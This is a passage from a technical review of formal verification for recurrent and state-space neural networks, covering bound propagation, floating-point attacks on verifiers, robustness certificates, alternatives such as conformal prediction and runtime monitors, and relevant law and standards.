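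### Can anyone verify these layers?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that layers like Mamba's are in one respect easier to verify than LSTMs. They use the simplest method, which tracks only a range for each number. Before step $t$, let the range of one entry of the state have middle $m_{t-1}$ and half-width $w_{t-1}$. If $a$ lies within $\delta_a$ of $\bar{a}$, and $u$ within $\delta_u$ of $\bar{u}$, the range after the step has

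$$m_t = \bar{a}\,m_{t-1} + \bar{u}, \qquad w_t = (\bar{a} + \delta_a)\,w_{t-1} + \delta_a\,|m_{t-1}| + \delta_u.$$

Suppose $a$ is always between 0.88 and 0.92 and $u$ between 0.95 and 1.05. The middle of the calculated range settles at 10 and its half-width at (0.02 × 10 + 0.05) / 0.08 = 3.125, so a state that starts at 0 never exceeds 13.125, however long the text is. The same method can fail completely for LSTMs. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM in which differences between states die out, but the calculated range still ends up at least 0.94 wide, however small the perturbation.

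Xie and Alanwar then trained two-layer models with vectors of 64 numbers to classify film reviews, and put other text in front of each review. The attacker could replace words with synonyms. With training designed for the purpose, one simplified GRU classified 83.7% of reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, they could certify the answer for any number of repetitions of a fixed passage in front of the review. But this version had a limited memory, and kept no detectable trace of a review when 4,096 neutral words followed it. When the text in front could be any sequence of eight chosen words, they could not certify any of the reviews.

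Their result for Mamba does not extend to the delta rule. With $\beta = 1$ and the key (0.6, 0.8), the matrix that multiplies the old state is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each new entry now mixes two old ones with opposite signs, so the calculated range can grow while the true one shrinks.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a limit on the sensitivity of a single Mamba state, and this limit also holds at every length. Mamba uses each input to compute a step size, which sets how quickly the state changes. When each input pulls the state towards a value between −1 and 1, a perturbation that changes only the step sizes, by at most 10%, cannot move the state by more than 0.2. The true maximum is at least 0.095, so this limit is fairly tight. But for whole blocks of a small trained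 model, their limits were more than 100,000 times the changes that attacks could produce.

Proof also faces theoretical obstacles. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every state-space model, whether some input leads to a given output. The problem becomes decidable if each value is stored in a fixed number of bits, as on a real computer, but researchers believe it is then still harder than NP-complete problems.

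Recurrence is still used, but it has moved into large hybrid models that are much harder to verify. No published verifier handles any of those in the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the main part of the 2026 verification competition, and a verifier would also have to analyse its attention layers.

### Harm from ordinary inputs

Another objection is that local robustness concerns small changes to an input, while many of the errors in earlier sections occurred on ordinary speech and text. Studies of those errors show that serious ones are common even without an attacker. The studies didn't measure injuries, so they can't show what share of real harm comes from each cause.

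One reply is that some systems do have attackers, most clearly a bank's speaker recogniser, though a thief with a cloned voice doesn't need to make tiny changes to a recording. Another is that verifiers can check other properties, such as whether the estimated risk of kidney injury can fall when creatinine rises.

The strongest reply is that small changes also occur without an attacker, because every laboratory test has a margin of error. If a creatinine result of 1.5 could be wrong by up to 5%, the true value lies between about 1.43 and 1.58. If the prediction changes within this range, it depends partly on chance, and a doctor might want to repeat the test before acting on it. With a proof that the prediction stays the same across the range, the doctor would know that repeating this test would not change the prediction.

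### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$. Reordered as $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, the same sum gives 1. Some hardware adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

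Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat a complete verifier for image classifiers:

1. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier only just declared the network robust at it.
2. They used the verifier to find a permitted change after which the correct answer only just won.
3. They made tiny random changes to that altered image until rounding errors tipped the network into a wrong answer.

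The attack was tested on 32 images from each of two collections, using five implementations of the same kind of network, for 320 cases in all. In 82 cases it found a wrong answer within the radius that the verifier had certified as safe. These were 16 of the 160 cases with handwritten digits and 66 of the 160 with small colour photographs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. A hidden part of the network detects the precision or order of the additions and changes the answer. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including ones that account for rounding in their own calculations, because the verifiers check the exact mathematical network and not the version that runs on a computer.

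Both attacks need special conditions. Jia and Rinard looked for images on the edge of robustness, and Szász and colleagues' attacker has to supply the network. A hospital that trains its own network and requires a comfortable margin would be much safer. Neither study tested RNNs, in which rounding errors could be worse because each step passes its error to the next. A rounding error of 0.0000001 at every step of the update $h_t = 1.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ could add up to 0.014 after 100 steps. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the total would stay below 0.000001.

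Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, as a safety margin, guarantees nothing unless someone also proves how large the rounding errors can be on the particular software and hardware. A cleaner solution is to run the network entirely on whole numbers, because the order of addition then makes no difference as long as the totals don't overflow. Firefox's translators and Google's 2018 phone recogniser already store their weights in 8 bits, but every operation, including those in the gates, must also avoid ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

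Rounding causes disputes about whether a counterexample is real. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to stay within the limits, with no tolerance, and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. This makes the result repeatable, but the same counterexample might still fail on another computer.

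### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of robustness can give a false sense of security. A certificate does not show that the network's answer is right, so the system may certify a recording that an attacker has already altered. A classifier that gave every input the same answer would receive a certificate for all of them.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look for a successful change. They note that the usual certificates limit the size of a change to each input, and so are unlikely to cover other kinds of change, such as rotating an image. Playing a recording slightly faster is a comparable change for speech. They conclude that the lack of a certificate may be the only reliable signal that certification gives in a working system.

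This criticism is strongest when a system certifies new inputs whose correct answers nobody knows. It is weaker when developers verify a network on labelled test data, because they know the answers and can count how many of the network's outputs are both correct and certified. It is also weaker for laboratory errors, where the danger is an unlucky measurement rather than an attacker who exploits the certificate.

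A missing certificate is a useful warning only if the verifier is precise. On Google's dataset of spoken words, the better version of Lin and colleagues' verifier certified 6% of recordings at −80 dB, so a system that sent every uncertified recording to a person would send 94% of them.

### Alternatives to proof

Human review protects against errors that nobody can define mathematically, provided the reviewer can compare the output with the source. If a translator caught nine in ten of the potentially harmful sentences in Khoong and colleagues' 100 sets of instructions, the number would fall from 15 to one or two in Spanish and from 50 to five in Chinese. No proof about a translation model offers comparable protection. Review is too slow for live captions, and it helps less with a kidney-risk score because the doctor has no source text to compare the score with.

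*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer when it is unsure. Take the invented voice scores from the section on speaker recognition, with ten attempts by the right person and ten by others. Instead of using one threshold, a bank could accept scores of at least 0.70, reject those below 0.45 and ask everyone in between for a code sent to their phone:

| | Accept | Ask for a code | Reject |
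|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Other people | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The voice check then makes no wrong decision in these 20 attempts, but it asks seven callers for a code. Google Chat's filters, which withhold doubtful summaries, work similarly. But abstaining prevents an error only if the system is unsure when it is wrong. A good voice clone scores high, so the bank would accept it without asking for a code.

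*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a list that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses and wants a rate of 90%. For each patient, the hospital subtracts the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cut-off, because the method takes 90% of the number of patients plus one, which is 100. If the cut-off is 0.7, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gave three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the list would contain the first two.

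The method works with any network, but the 90% holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones. The 90% is also an average, so the rate could be 92% for men and 70% for women unless the hospital calibrates the list separately for each group. The method suits diagnoses better than translations, because a sentence has too many possible translations to list.

*Randomised smoothing* comes closest to a robustness proof. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. As Cullen and colleagues explain, the vote cannot change if the total size of an alteration is below

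$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_1$ is a lower limit on the share of votes for the most common answer, $p_2$ is an upper limit on the share for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

A one-second recording of a word might have 16,000 samples and a peak of 1. If the network outputs the same word for the original and for 100 copies with added noise of strength 0.01, one can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 97% of all possible noisy copies. This gives a certified radius of about 0.019. A change of 0.0001 (−80 dB) to every sample has a total size of 0.013, so the certificate covers it. At that level, Lin and colleagues' verifier certified only a few words in a hundred.

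This is a calculation, not an experiment, and a real recogniser might change its answer on some noisy copies. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty. But the method doesn't use the network's internals, so it works equally well for an LSTM, a transformer or a hybrid. The main drawback is having to run the network 100 times for each recording.

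A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks each of the network's outputs before it takes effect. For instance, it could block any insulin dose above a set limit. If the monitor's code is correct, the limit holds for every input, and nobody has to verify the network. The monitor would not block a dose that was within the limit but wrong for the patient.

### Cheaper proofs about software

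Proofs about ordinary code, such as a monitor's, became much easier to produce in 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years.

Little of this carries over directly to neural networks. A programmer can specify that a program never reads outside its memory, and can usually divide the proof into parts that match the parts of the program. A trained network has millions of weights with no such divisions, and verifying it is difficult mainly because there are too many cases to check or the approximation is too loose. A language model that writes proofs quickly solves neither problem, and it cannot supply the missing definition of a faithful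 translation.

Claude or a similar model could also help indirectly. It could verify the code around a network, including monitors and the programs that check a verifier's results, and it might suggest better inductive invariants. Jacoby and colleagues' tool tries only limits that grow steadily with time. A language model could propose other forms, and the tool would still check each one. Nobody appears to have tried this on a recurrent speech or clinical network.

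### Law and standards

None of the main rules for these uses requires formal proof. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to identifying the problem. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, to allow human oversight and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. Developers must test these systems against metrics they define in advance, but they can choose the technical methods.

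The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that evaluates job applicants, AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Its biometric identification category excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a bank's voice login. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

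The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report how they tested a device, give separate results for groups such as women and men, and plan how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft does not call for proofs.

As issued in 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions about medicines would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

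Technical standards go further than the law. ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, includes a part on how to use formal methods. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues write that this standard, another for road vehicles, and a technical report on AI and functional safety all recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. Companies have to follow such recommendations only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. Fink and colleagues, who work on control systems at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, limit their review to feed-forward networks because recurrent ones are "significantly more challenging to verify".
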